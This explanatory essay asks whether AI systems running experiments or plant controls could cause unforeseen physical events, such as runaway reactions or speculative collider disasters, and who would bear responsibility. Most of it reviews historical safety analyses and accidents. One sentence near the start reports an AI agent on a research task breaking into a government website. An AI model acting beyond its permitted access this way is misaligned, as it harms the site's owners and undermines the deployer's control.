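# Whether AI systems could cause unexpected physical events, and how responsibility would be established

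## What counts as an unexpected physical event caused by AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to choose experiments and run them on real instruments, and the same kind of software can send commands to a pump, a heater or a chemical reactor. An error in such a system can cause overheating, a buildup of pressure or a broken machine, rather than just incorrect text as in a chatbot. Could one of these systems cause a physical event that nobody predicted, and who would be responsible if it did? The possible events range from a runaway chemical reaction to, most speculatively, a process unknown to physics.

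Physics, chemistry and the record of past accidents can help determine whether AI could cause an unexpected physical event. Responsibility for one is a matter for ethics, law and accident investigation. AI companies already face questions of responsibility over other kinds of harm. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be researching public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government website. Both the companies that build such agents and the companies that deploy them could be liable, according to Live Science's *'Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it'*.

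What people could have known beforehand affects both whether an event counts as unexpected and who is responsible for it. An engineer who ignored a published warning is easy to blame. When nobody could have known of the danger, some philosophers see a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed for it.

### Unexpected to whom

An *unexpected physical event* is a physical effect that the people responsible for the activity had not predicted, whether or not anyone could have predicted it from known physics. This includes effects that people considered and wrongly dismissed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's 2025 research agenda on artificial general intelligence (AGI), recounts that scientists building the first atomic bombs in the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, and had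 to rule this out by theoretical analysis. If their analysis had been wrong and the atmosphere had ignited, the fire would still have been unexpected.

Unexpected physical events include harmless ones. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites the definition of an "AI incident" from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which requires harm to people, property, critical infrastructure, legal rights or the environment. The OECD separately classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm as "AI hazards". An unexpected physical event may be an incident, a hazard or neither.

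The harder part of the definition is the word "unexpected", because people differ in what they know. An effect can surprise all scientists, only the engineers who designed the plant, or only the people present when it happens. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002) covers 167 serious incidents in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001 in which a chemical reaction ran out of control. In over 90 percent of them, the hazard was already in publicly available literature. The board called its data limited, and a busy plant would not always find a published hazard. Still, the companies it surveyed did not generally use the handbooks and computer tools that would have helped them look.

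Three kinds of event follow from this, and they need names.

- *New physics*: the effect lies outside the known laws of nature. When Henri Becquerel found in 1896 that uranium salts darkened photographic plates through black paper, no law of the time accounted for it. The frightening versions are hypothetical, such as the scenarios in which a particle collider creates something that consumes the matter around it.
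- *Untested conditions*: known laws produce the effect, but in conditions that nobody had modelled or tested properly. The American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo, in 1954, released about two and a half times the energy that its designers had predicted.
- *Overlooked hazard*: the effect is in the textbooks, and this plant or this team missed it. A driver pumps a delivery into the wrong tank, say, and two liquids that any handbook lists as incompatible react.

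These categories are harder to separate than the list suggests. Google DeepMind's agenda uses "ice-nine", a fictional material from a 1963 Kurt Vonnegut novel, to illustrate what might go wrong if an AI system designed a compound with unexpected destructive properties. A solid with an unforeseen structure could obey every known physical law, and it would then belong under untested conditions, even though it would look like new physics to a witness.

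The line between untested conditions and an overlooked hazard is harder to draw, and it matters more. Whether a substance is dangerous depends on its temperature, pressure, quantity and concentration, and on the other contents of the vessel, including impurities that speed up a reaction. A mixture can be well documented at one temperature and unstudied fifteen degrees higher. About 60 percent of the Chemical Safety Board's incidents involved chemicals that the standard American rating system for instability either did not rate or rated as "no special hazard". The board concluded that lists of dangerous chemicals were an inadequate basis for regulation. It wanted regulators to consider adding to a plant's hazard analysis, among other things, the highest operating temperature that avoids decomposition, the breakdown of a substance into simpler ones, which can release heat and gas. So when someone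 claims that a hazard was "known", it is fair to ask at what temperature and in what quantity.

### Accidents, misuse, and the step from advice to operation

Deliberate misuse does not count, because a person who uses an AI system to sabotage a plant predicts and wants the effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats malicious use and malfunctions as separate classes of risk. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes structural risks, which fit neither class. One example, from the research centre GovAI's summary of the paper, is that AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence even if no system fails and no one misuses it. Such risks build up slowly and have little bearing on a sudden event such as a burst vessel.

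Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* further divides accidental harm by what the AI system knew. A harmful output is a *mistake* if the system did not know that it would lead to harm the developer did not intend, and the behaviour is *misaligned* if the system did know. Here "know" covers any factor that the system could in principle predict because the factor is present in the system or its training, even if the system could not put it into words.

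That test depends on what the AI system knew, while whether an event is unexpected depends on what people knew, so the two can give different answers. Suppose an AI model has learned from an obscure paper that a mixture becomes unstable above a certain temperature, but recommends a higher one to plant staff who have never read the paper. Under Google DeepMind's broad definition of knowing, this looks more like misalignment than a mistake, but the staff would not expect the explosion in either case.

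The same paper considers it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could cause severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of humanity, because industry already has safety engineering that should keep working if people also apply it to AI systems. It considers severe harm from mistakes most plausible in military use and in scientific research where an AI system develops something new without recognising the danger. The argument is reasonable for harm on that scale but less reassuring for a single plant. The Chemical Safety Board had information on causes for only a minority of its incidents, but in more than 60 percent of those, the company had inadequate practices for identifying or evaluating hazards, which are among the precautions the argument relies on.

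How an AI system could cause a physical event depends on what people have connected it to. A system that only gives advice can cause one through a person who follows the advice. Language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, can write an experimental protocol that is correct in form but physically dangerous, which *Safe-SDL* (2026) calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". A person carrying out the protocol may notice the problem, but a system that operates equipment can act without that check. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a false statement is undesirable, but an incorrect command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment or create a hazard. According to *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), one wrong command about temperature or the order of ingredients can start a fire or an explosion. These warnings describe what a command can do and don't show how often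 accidents happen.

Many systems fall between giving advice and acting without human review. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* describes AutoLabs, a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States that turns a scientist's description of an experiment into instructions for a laboratory robot. AutoLabs checks its draft against a list of criteria. The instructions are much more than advice, since the robot can execute them directly, but a human reviews them first.

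### The agent and the people around it

An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model chooses actions, carries them out through tools or equipment, and acts on the results. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the agent gathers context, takes action, and observes the outcome. It measures autonomy by how independently the agent acts, from pausing often for approval to deciding and executing on its own. People still supply the goal and the tools, but the agent chooses how to reach the goal, and an instruction that seems clear to its author may leave several ways to carry it out. The *International AI Safety Report* describes agents as a heightened risk because humans have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

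Three parties are involved with the agent. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the AI model or built the system that it sells or offers to others. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system, such as a laboratory or the owner of a plant. The *operator* is the person who supervises the equipment and can approve or stop an action. One organisation can fill more than one role, but the information is usually split between organisations, because the developer knows how it trained the model and the deployer knows what it connected the model to. Ezell and colleagues advise both developers and deployers on keeping records.

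An *interlock* is a device or rule that blocks a command or shuts equipment down when a reading reaches a limit that somebody chose in advance, regardless of who gave the command. Google DeepMind's paper discusses a related safeguard, the "shield", which verifies that an AI system's actions are safe before they take effect in the physical world, and cites its use in cooling data centres.

A system built at the University of Toronto has working versions of most of these parts. It belongs to a *self-driving laboratory*, where software plans experiments and robots or instruments carry them out. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent connected to an instrument that separates and identifies the substances in a sample measured the products of 28 small trial reactions. A human expert approved the objective, the method, the number of injections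 into the instrument and the samples the agent could use beforehand. Within those limits, the agent could act without asking again. It once worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results. The expert could stop it at any moment, and the laboratory kept control of the interlocks.

When the agent tried to submit a measurement before the researcher had switched on its permission to act, the software refused. Later, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 so that every sample could be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new figure was entered directly into the record, outside the formal approval procedure. Liu and colleagues report this as a limitation of their design. A second limitation matters more for physical accidents. The software checks whether the agent has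 permission, whether the method is on the approved list and whether the instrument is free, but it does not judge whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. This mattered little here because the reactions were a fifth of a millilitre.

### An invented accident at a pilot plant

The accident described here is invented, as are the company, the plant and the chemistry.

A chemical company runs a pilot plant, a small installation for trying out a process before full-scale production. The reactor is a closed, heated vessel. The company's engineers have tested the process at 140 °C. An interlock cuts off the heating if the temperature reaches 160 °C, and an emergency vent releases gas if the pressure gets too high.

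The company has bought an AI agent from a developer and connected it to the reactor's controls. The company tells the agent to raise the yield, the share of the raw material that ends up as product. The agent proposes raising the temperature from 140 °C to 155 °C. The operator on duty approves, and the agent makes the change. The interlock does not block it because 155 °C is below the interlock's limit.

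At 150 °C the mixture in the vessel begins to decompose, giving off heat and gas. Nobody had recorded this decomposition before. The pressure rises, and the vessel bursts because the emergency vent is too small to release the gas as fast as it forms.

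## Could an AI experiment set off something physics does not predict?

The hypothetical accident at the pilot plant involves only ordinary chemistry, even though nobody had recorded the reaction that burst the vessel. No known mechanism would let an experiment cause a catastrophe through an effect outside the known laws of nature, whether people or an AI system designed the experiment. Physicists have still had to consider the possibility, usually shortly before switching on a new machine, and their arguments are the starting point for asking whether AI makes any difference.

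The best-documented case is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built to collide gold nuclei at close to the speed of light. In July 1999, as the laboratory prepared to start the collider, the London *Sunday Times* ran an article titled "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth". Brookhaven's director asked a committee of physicists to review the danger. Opponents of colliders also went to court over their fears.

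### What each collider disaster would need

Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, examined three scenarios: a black hole, a collapse of empty space into a different state, and a particle that converts ordinary matter into a copy of itself. In all three, the danger depends on how concentrated a collision's energy is rather than on the total amount. They point out that a batter hitting a fastball involves far more total energy than a particle collision in a collider.

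A black hole forms when matter is so dense that not even light can escape its gravity. This happens when the ratio 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where M is the mass, R is the size of the region that holds it, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that all the energy of a RHIC collision ends up inside the flattened nuclei, which overstates the density, and still got a ratio of about 10⁻²².

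The second scenario is *vacuum decay*. Physicists treat empty space as a medium that can exist in several states, roughly as water can be liquid or solid. If a state with lower energy than the present one exists, a violent enough disturbance might tip a small region into it. The change would then spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. RHIC could set this off only if the present vacuum is unstable in this way and the collisions are violent enough. Theory suggests that the trigger would take far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply, but Jaffe and colleagues did not think theory alone could settle the matter.

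They gave most attention to *strangelets*. Atomic nuclei consist of up and down quarks, and a strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of matter that also contains many of the heavier strange quarks. For RHIC to produce a dangerous one, four conditions would have to hold.

- Strange matter is stable in bulk, without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star.
- Very small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest in surrounding material.
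- A collision between heavy nuclei can make such a lump.
- The stable form of strange matter has a negative electric charge.

A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, gather electrons and sit harmlessly in the wall of the machine like an unusual atom. A negative one would attract and absorb a nucleus, releasing energy. This would make it positive, but it could capture electrons until it became negative again, and then absorb another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues knew of no absolute barrier to this growth once it had begun, so they looked closely at whether it could begin.

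Physicists thought heavy-ion collisions were very unlikely to produce a dangerous strangelet, a small lump of strange matter. Most calculations give strange matter a positive charge, and small lumps should be less stable than large ones. A strangelet is also cold compared with a heavy-ion collision, so making one there would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. A calculation that deliberately favored strangelet production gave one negative strangelet, about as heavy as 20 protons, for every 10⁴⁶ collisions. The experimenters planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years.

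### The cosmic-ray argument

Theory can be wrong, so the reviewers also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles, including heavy nuclei, that travel through space. Some carry far more energy than any accelerator can provide. When they strike each other or the Moon, the collisions resemble those inside a collider.

If each collision has a small probability p of starting a disaster, N natural collisions should have caused about N × p disasters. If there is no sign of any, p is probably not much larger than 1/N. Multiplying that upper limit by the number of collisions planned at the machine gives an upper limit on the risk of running it.

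The limit is strongest for vacuum decay. In 1983, the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees estimated how many relevant collisions had occurred close enough for a spreading bubble of new vacuum to have reached us by now. For iron nuclei at RHIC's energies, the number is about 10⁴⁷. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that figure gives a ceiling of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the probability that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay. Nuclei as heavy as gold are much rarer in cosmic rays, and counting only those raises the ceiling to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still negligible.

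For strangelets, the reviewers used the Moon as evidence because it has no atmosphere to shield it and plenty of iron in its surface. Over five billion years, about 10²⁸ iron nuclei from space have hit iron nuclei on the Moon with at least the energy of the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator. A dangerous strangelet that came to rest there would have converted the whole Moon into strange matter.

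*Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) identifies a gap in the argument that the Moon's survival under cosmic rays shows RHIC is safe. At RHIC, two beams of equal energy collide head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and the products move at nearly the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would almost certainly break up against other nuclei before it stopped. If collisions produce strangelets only at rest relative to the colliding pair, the Moon could have survived even if RHIC were dangerous.

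To close the loophole, Dar and colleagues considered the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet nearly head-on in space. A slow strangelet made there would drift with the surrounding gas until some of the gas formed a star, which the strangelet would then consume, probably in an explosion like a supernova. A typical galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae in a thousand years, so strangelets cannot be causing more than that. From this, they calculated that the chance of producing such a strangelet is at most 10⁻¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years of RHIC.

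### Where the argument weakens

The ceiling on risk inferred from the Moon's survival depends on which natural collisions count as equivalent to gold striking gold at RHIC. Kent (2003) documented in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the ceiling also changed between versions of the review. The last column below multiplies the revised ceiling by a world population of six billion, as Kent did to judge its size.

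| Natural collisions treated as equivalent | First ceiling, ten years of RHIC | Revised ceiling | Expected deaths at the revised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, AGS energies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 0.1 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energies | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Gold-like nuclei on iron, AGS energies | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |

With gold-like nuclei on iron at RHIC's own energies, the revised ceiling is 1, which is no limit at all.

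The first version of the review said that the ceilings of 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ still left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 ceiling on the chance of destroying the Earth. The reviewers withdrew the phrase and added that they were not trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. They also refined their calculation, which lowered each ceiling tenfold. According to Kent, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003.

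Even the upper limit on risk derived from supernovae is less reassuring in Kent's terms, because 2 × 10⁻⁸ multiplied by six billion people is 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. British radiation policy at the time aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill a handful of people below one in a million. Kent calculated that a consistent policy would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be far below 10⁻¹⁵.

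These figures, including the 10⁻⁵, are upper bounds on the risk rather than estimates of it. Kent says explicitly that the true risk may be zero, and that it is zero if current theory is right. His criticism shows that the evidence from the Moon is not enough to establish safety by itself. The revised review accepts this and bases its conclusion on theory.

The ceilings also depend on some theory. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined the assumptions as a devil's advocate. Strangelets might form only when gold meets gold, in which case the iron on the Moon provides no evidence about them. Or they might survive between a millionth of a second and a million years, long enough for one made in a laboratory to start consuming the Earth, but too short for one made in space to end up in a star. Jaffe and colleagues considered such possibilities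 contrived, and pointed out that a gap in the evidence does not make a dangerous strangelet easier to produce. They conceded, however, that under worst-case assumptions "there is no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit".

Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the cosmic-ray argument only after RHIC had been running for five years (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008, *Probing the Improbable*). If cosmic rays did sometimes destroy planets, anyone able to ask about the danger would be living on a planet that had been lucky so far, so our own survival is weak evidence of safety. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by considering when planets form. If disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Their corrected upper limit on the risk from accelerators was 10⁻¹² per year, so the conclusion still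 held, but it now also depended on a model of planet formation.

### Igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's physicists asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and they had no record of natural nuclear explosions in air to help them answer. A bomb might heat the air until nitrogen nuclei fused and released energy. The reaction could spread only if the hot air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation, so the physicists compared those two rates.

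Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They made pessimistic assumptions about how readily nitrogen nuclei react, and found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary and dates the report to 1946, the year after the first bombs. However, as Kent notes, the report left a "distant probability" that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way, and it recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

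Kent traces the figure of a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world to an interview with Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, which the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* on 8 March 1959. In Buck's account, three in a million was the highest chance of catastrophe that Compton would accept, and the calculation put the chance slightly lower, although people often cite the figure as the physicists' result. LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe, nor anything from which a reader could derive one.

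In 2000, Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, about Compton's figure. Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had probably made it up "off the top of his head", and that it was "far, far too large". As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, so he probably did say something like it.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

All of these assessments have a limitation that more careful physics cannot entirely remove. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can only give the probability of X if A is true. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as

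P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The first product covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also there is a one in a thousand chance that the report has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. Multiplying these last two chances gives a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. Nearly all of the risk therefore comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

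Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine that CERN was about to start near Geneva. For the sake of argument, they assumed that its safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. If the safety case put the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, most of the total risk would still come from the possibility of a flaw, as long as the chance of disaster given a flaw was above 1 in 100,000.

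They then asked how small the chance of disaster would have to be for the LHC to be worth running. As an illustration, they set the limit at 1,000 expected deaths. Since a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, its probability would have to be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing this by the 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed shows that the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

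The estimate in "Probing the Improbable" that 1 in 10,000 papers is seriously flawed looks too low. The paper cites a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. The supernova argument of Dar and colleagues takes about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3 percent.

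The 0.15 percent chance of disaster if a safety report contains an error is harder to judge. An error removes a reason for confidence, but it does not show how a collider could destroy the Earth. Someone who knows how many separate conditions a dangerous strangelet requires could reasonably put the chance far below 0.15 percent even after finding an error. That is a judgement about physics and cannot be tested with the formula.

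Ord and colleagues also considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answered that a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This answer is reasonable for pencils, but how far it applies to colliders depends on how plausible one finds a disaster from black holes, vacuum decay or strangelets.

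They advise building a safety case from several arguments that do not all depend on the same assumption. They praise a 2008 study of black holes at the LHC by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which gives three arguments that would all have to fail for the LHC to be dangerous. First, several different theories imply that any black hole made there would evaporate almost at once. Second, a black hole that did not evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago. Third, long-lived, neutral black holes would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

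### Whether AI changes the picture

The cosmic-ray argument covers only experiments that resemble something in nature. An AI system searching enormous numbers of designs could propose one with no natural counterpart, such as a material whose atoms would never fall into that arrangement by chance.

*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) discusses ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes any ocean it touches. Ice-nine could be easy to make and still never have formed by accident, because water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random motion have produced only a minute fraction of them. Someone who understood water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangements. Nielsen has a human adversary in mind and does not claim that such a material is likely to exist, but his reasoning applies equally to an AI system that is good at directing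 a search.

Nielsen was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asks in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* whether continued technological development will eventually uncover something that devastates civilisation. One of his categories, the *type-0 vulnerability*, is a technology with a hidden danger that would cause the people who discover it to devastate civilisation by accident.

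To show how such a danger could stay hidden, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Fires do not occur there naturally, because carbon dioxide smothers them. But an inhabitant who produced a little oxygen and a strong spark could ignite the sand. Magnesium burns hot enough to break up carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so the fire would spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have found this idea absurd before they understood the chemistry.

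Burning magnesium is ordinary chemistry, so the fire, though a persuasive example, belongs with ice-nine as a case of known physics under untested conditions. Both examples give reason to worry about what an AI system might find within known physics, but much less reason to expect it to find something beyond it.

The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that there is little room for unknown physics, at least at everyday energies. Modern particle physics rests on quantum field theory, which describes particles as vibrations in fields that fill space. Within that framework, if an unknown particle could noticeably affect ordinary atoms, then colliding ordinary particles should also produce it. Physicists would have found such a particle in accelerators by now, unless it interacts too weakly or disappears too quickly to matter in everyday life. Carroll concludes that physicists already know the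 laws that govern everyday matter. He does not claim the same for the interior of a black hole or the first moments of the universe. Even where physicists know the laws, they cannot calculate everything that follows from them.

Carroll's argument covers some experiments that the cosmic-ray argument does not. Physicists have cooled atoms to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, colder than any known place in nature, so no natural event provides evidence that those experiments are safe. But the energies involved are tiny and well within the range where Carroll's argument applies. The same is true of the temperatures in a chemical reactor or a self-driving laboratory.

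To get beyond that range, an AI system would need to concentrate far more energy. The LHC occupies a 27-kilometre tunnel and took thousands of people many years to build. AI agents have begun to help run accelerators, but the machine's design already fixes the maximum energy it can deliver. A very capable system might invent a more compact machine, but the cosmic-ray argument would still apply at energies far above the LHC's. Jaffe and colleagues report Hut and Rees's conclusion that even proton collisions above 10⁸ TeV have happened often enough in nature to count as safe with respect to vacuum decay. That energy is about seven million times the LHC's design energy of 14 TeV.

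A system that could design such a machine would probably also understand the physics well enough to foresee the danger. The history of nuclear weapons gives some support for this. Nielsen notes that physicists had to learn a great deal before anyone could see that bringing two lumps of metal together might destroy a city, and by the time they could build the bomb, they could also ask whether it would ignite the air.

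An AI system could fail to foresee a disaster if it trusted the wrong theory. Suppose two theories fit every existing measurement equally well, but under conditions nobody has tried, the simpler one predicts nothing unusual and the more complicated one predicts a disaster. Scientists generally prefer the simpler theory in such cases. A system trained on their work might do the same, and could then run the experiment with complete confidence that it was safe.

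A gap in known physics has misled people before, though harmlessly. Ord and colleagues describe how Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. His physics was sound as far as it went, but more careful arithmetic would not have corrected the estimate, because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which heats the planet from within.

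Still, this shows only that an AI system could be wrong in a way that people have been wrong before. Someone would have to explain what the more complicated theory is and how it makes a particular experiment disastrous, and nobody has done so for any experiment within reach of an AI system. AI could make more of a difference to how experiments are checked for safety. If an AI system designs an experiment and a second copy of the same model reviews it, the two are likely to share a preference for the simpler theory, so the review would do little to reduce the chance that the safety argument is flawed.

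## How known physics produces surprises

Surprises within known physics are much better documented than collider disasters, and some have killed people. Experts in nuclear weapons, fuel chemistry and medicine have all trusted predictions that had held under familiar conditions but failed under new ones. An AI system that searches for a better recipe or design relies on the same kind of prediction, and the search tends to lead it to cases where the prediction is wrong.

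### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released as much energy as 15 million tonnes of TNT (15 megatons). Accounts differ on the yield its designers expected. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the legal fight over the Large Hadron Collider, gives 5 megatons, and many histories give 6. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, put the actual yield at roughly twice the expected one. Fallout reached the inhabitants of two atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One crew member died six months later.

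The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium, which is a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, one of lithium's two stable forms. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The other 60 percent was lithium-7, which a fast neutron can also split into tritium and helium, with a neutron left over to cause further reactions. According to this account, the designers had treated lithium-7 as inert.

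Bates and Chadwick of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call this explanation false. Modern Los Alamos calculations show that lithium-7 contributed little to Bravo's yield, and Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with its own software. Physicists did know little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put its tritium production at about a seventh of the modern value, though for only one of the possible reactions, and by July the Los Alamos estimate had risen more than sixfold.

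The reaction was not a complete surprise either. A year before the test, the chemist Willard Libby had pointed out to fellow government advisers that lithium-7 also yields tritium. He wanted measurements before anyone spent $150 million on a plant to produce lithium-6.

Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may have misjudged how materials behave under extreme heat and pressure, but this is a guess, and they say the real reason may never be fully understood. Their paper gives no figures from the new calculations, so outsiders cannot check them. If they are right, the designers had a faulty calculation for a new type of bomb, and for 70 years people blamed the error on one wrong assumption when nobody knew its cause.

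### T2 Laboratories

The failed assumption is much clearer in the explosion that destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small chemical company in Jacksonville, Florida, on 19 December 2007. It killed four people, injured 32 and threw debris up to a mile. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reconstructs how it happened.

T2 made a petrol additive called MCMT. The first step was to react molten sodium with an organic compound in a solvent called diglyme. This reaction gives off heat, which speeds it up. As a rule of thumb, reaction rates double with every 10 °C rise, while the heat a cooling system removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the vessel and the coolant. If the mixture gets hot enough, it produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the temperature rises faster and faster.

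One of T2's two owners, a chemist, had developed the process by running about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. He reported no extreme heating, but his tests never went above 193 °C. When the board later had a laboratory heat the same recipe in a sealed cell, a different reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, began above 199 °C. This was the reaction that had destroyed the plant. In the laboratory test, it raised the temperature by 1,300 °C per minute, and the pressure burst the cell.

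The small reactor was also misleading because it needed occasional heating and no cooling, whereas the plant's reactor, which held about 9,300 litres, needed cooling to stay under control. A mixture produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If a vessel keeps the same shape but has 9,300 times the volume, it has about one twenty-first as much surface per litre. A reaction that needs occasional heating in the laboratory can therefore overheat badly in a plant.

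Three of T2's first ten full-scale batches heated up unexpectedly, and one of them became a runaway reaction. The company changed the recipe after each batch, so it never isolated the cause. In 2005, it made the batches a third larger without any documented analysis of how that would affect the cooling. The explosion happened during batch 175, by which time the staff presumably thought the process was safe because of how most of the earlier batches had gone.

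That day the cooling failed, for reasons the U.S. Chemical Safety Board could not determine, and there was no backup. The reactor had a metal disk designed to burst and release pressure, but T2 had sized it for normal operation. The disk opened at about 28 bar. By then, according to the board, probably no opening of any size could have saved the vessel. A disk set to open at about 5 bar would probably have let the solvent boil off and carry heat away before the destructive reaction began.

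The board's literature search found nothing published on the reactivity hazards of making MCMT, so in that respect T2 was operating under untested conditions. But the general causes of runaway reactions were well documented, and a consultant had told the company that it needed a formal hazard study, which it apparently never carried out. The ACS GCI Pharmaceutical Roundtable's *Further Analysis of the T2 Incident & Recommended Reading* puts the safe limit for T2's process at 100 °C, to leave a margin of 100 °C below the temperature of the dangerous reaction. The company routinely ran the process at about 190 °C.

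Dangerous reactions can start within a reactor's usual operating range. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Givaudan Second Investigation Update* (2025) covers an explosion in a reactor that was making caramel colouring from ingredients including sugar, phosphoric acid and water. In tests, the mixture started to decompose at about 108 °C. According to the board's findings, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2025), both the mixture and the sugar alone could undergo runaway reactions within the reactor's normal range of temperature and pressure.

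### Ritonavir

A surprise can also come from a substance that chemists have made many times without trouble. In 1996, Abbott Laboratories began selling the HIV drug ritonavir as a liquid and as capsules of concentrated solution. Many drugs can form more than one kind of crystal, and these forms, called *polymorphs*, can differ greatly in how well they dissolve. *Dealing with the Impact of Ritonavir Polymorphs* (Chemburkar, Bauer and colleagues, 2000) reports that Abbott knew of only one form and had looked for others without success.

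In early 1998, Abbott's ritonavir capsules began to fail a routine test of how well they dissolved, because a new form of the drug, Form II, was crystallising inside them. Form II was more stable than the original, Form I, and only about a fifth as soluble in mixtures of alcohol and water. Abbott had filled the capsules with a solution containing almost as much ritonavir as it could hold without Form I crystallising, which was far more than it could hold once Form II existed.

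Form II crystals also act as templates for more Form II. Within days of the first samples reaching Abbott's laboratory, every batch made there came out as Form II. Scientists who had been exposed to Form II then visited the company's factory in Italy, where nobody had detected it before, and it soon appeared there too. Chemburkar and colleagues leave open whether this was a coincidence. According to *Norvir Advisory*, the transcript of a company briefing, Abbott had a few weeks to switch production from capsules to liquid for 70,000 patients.

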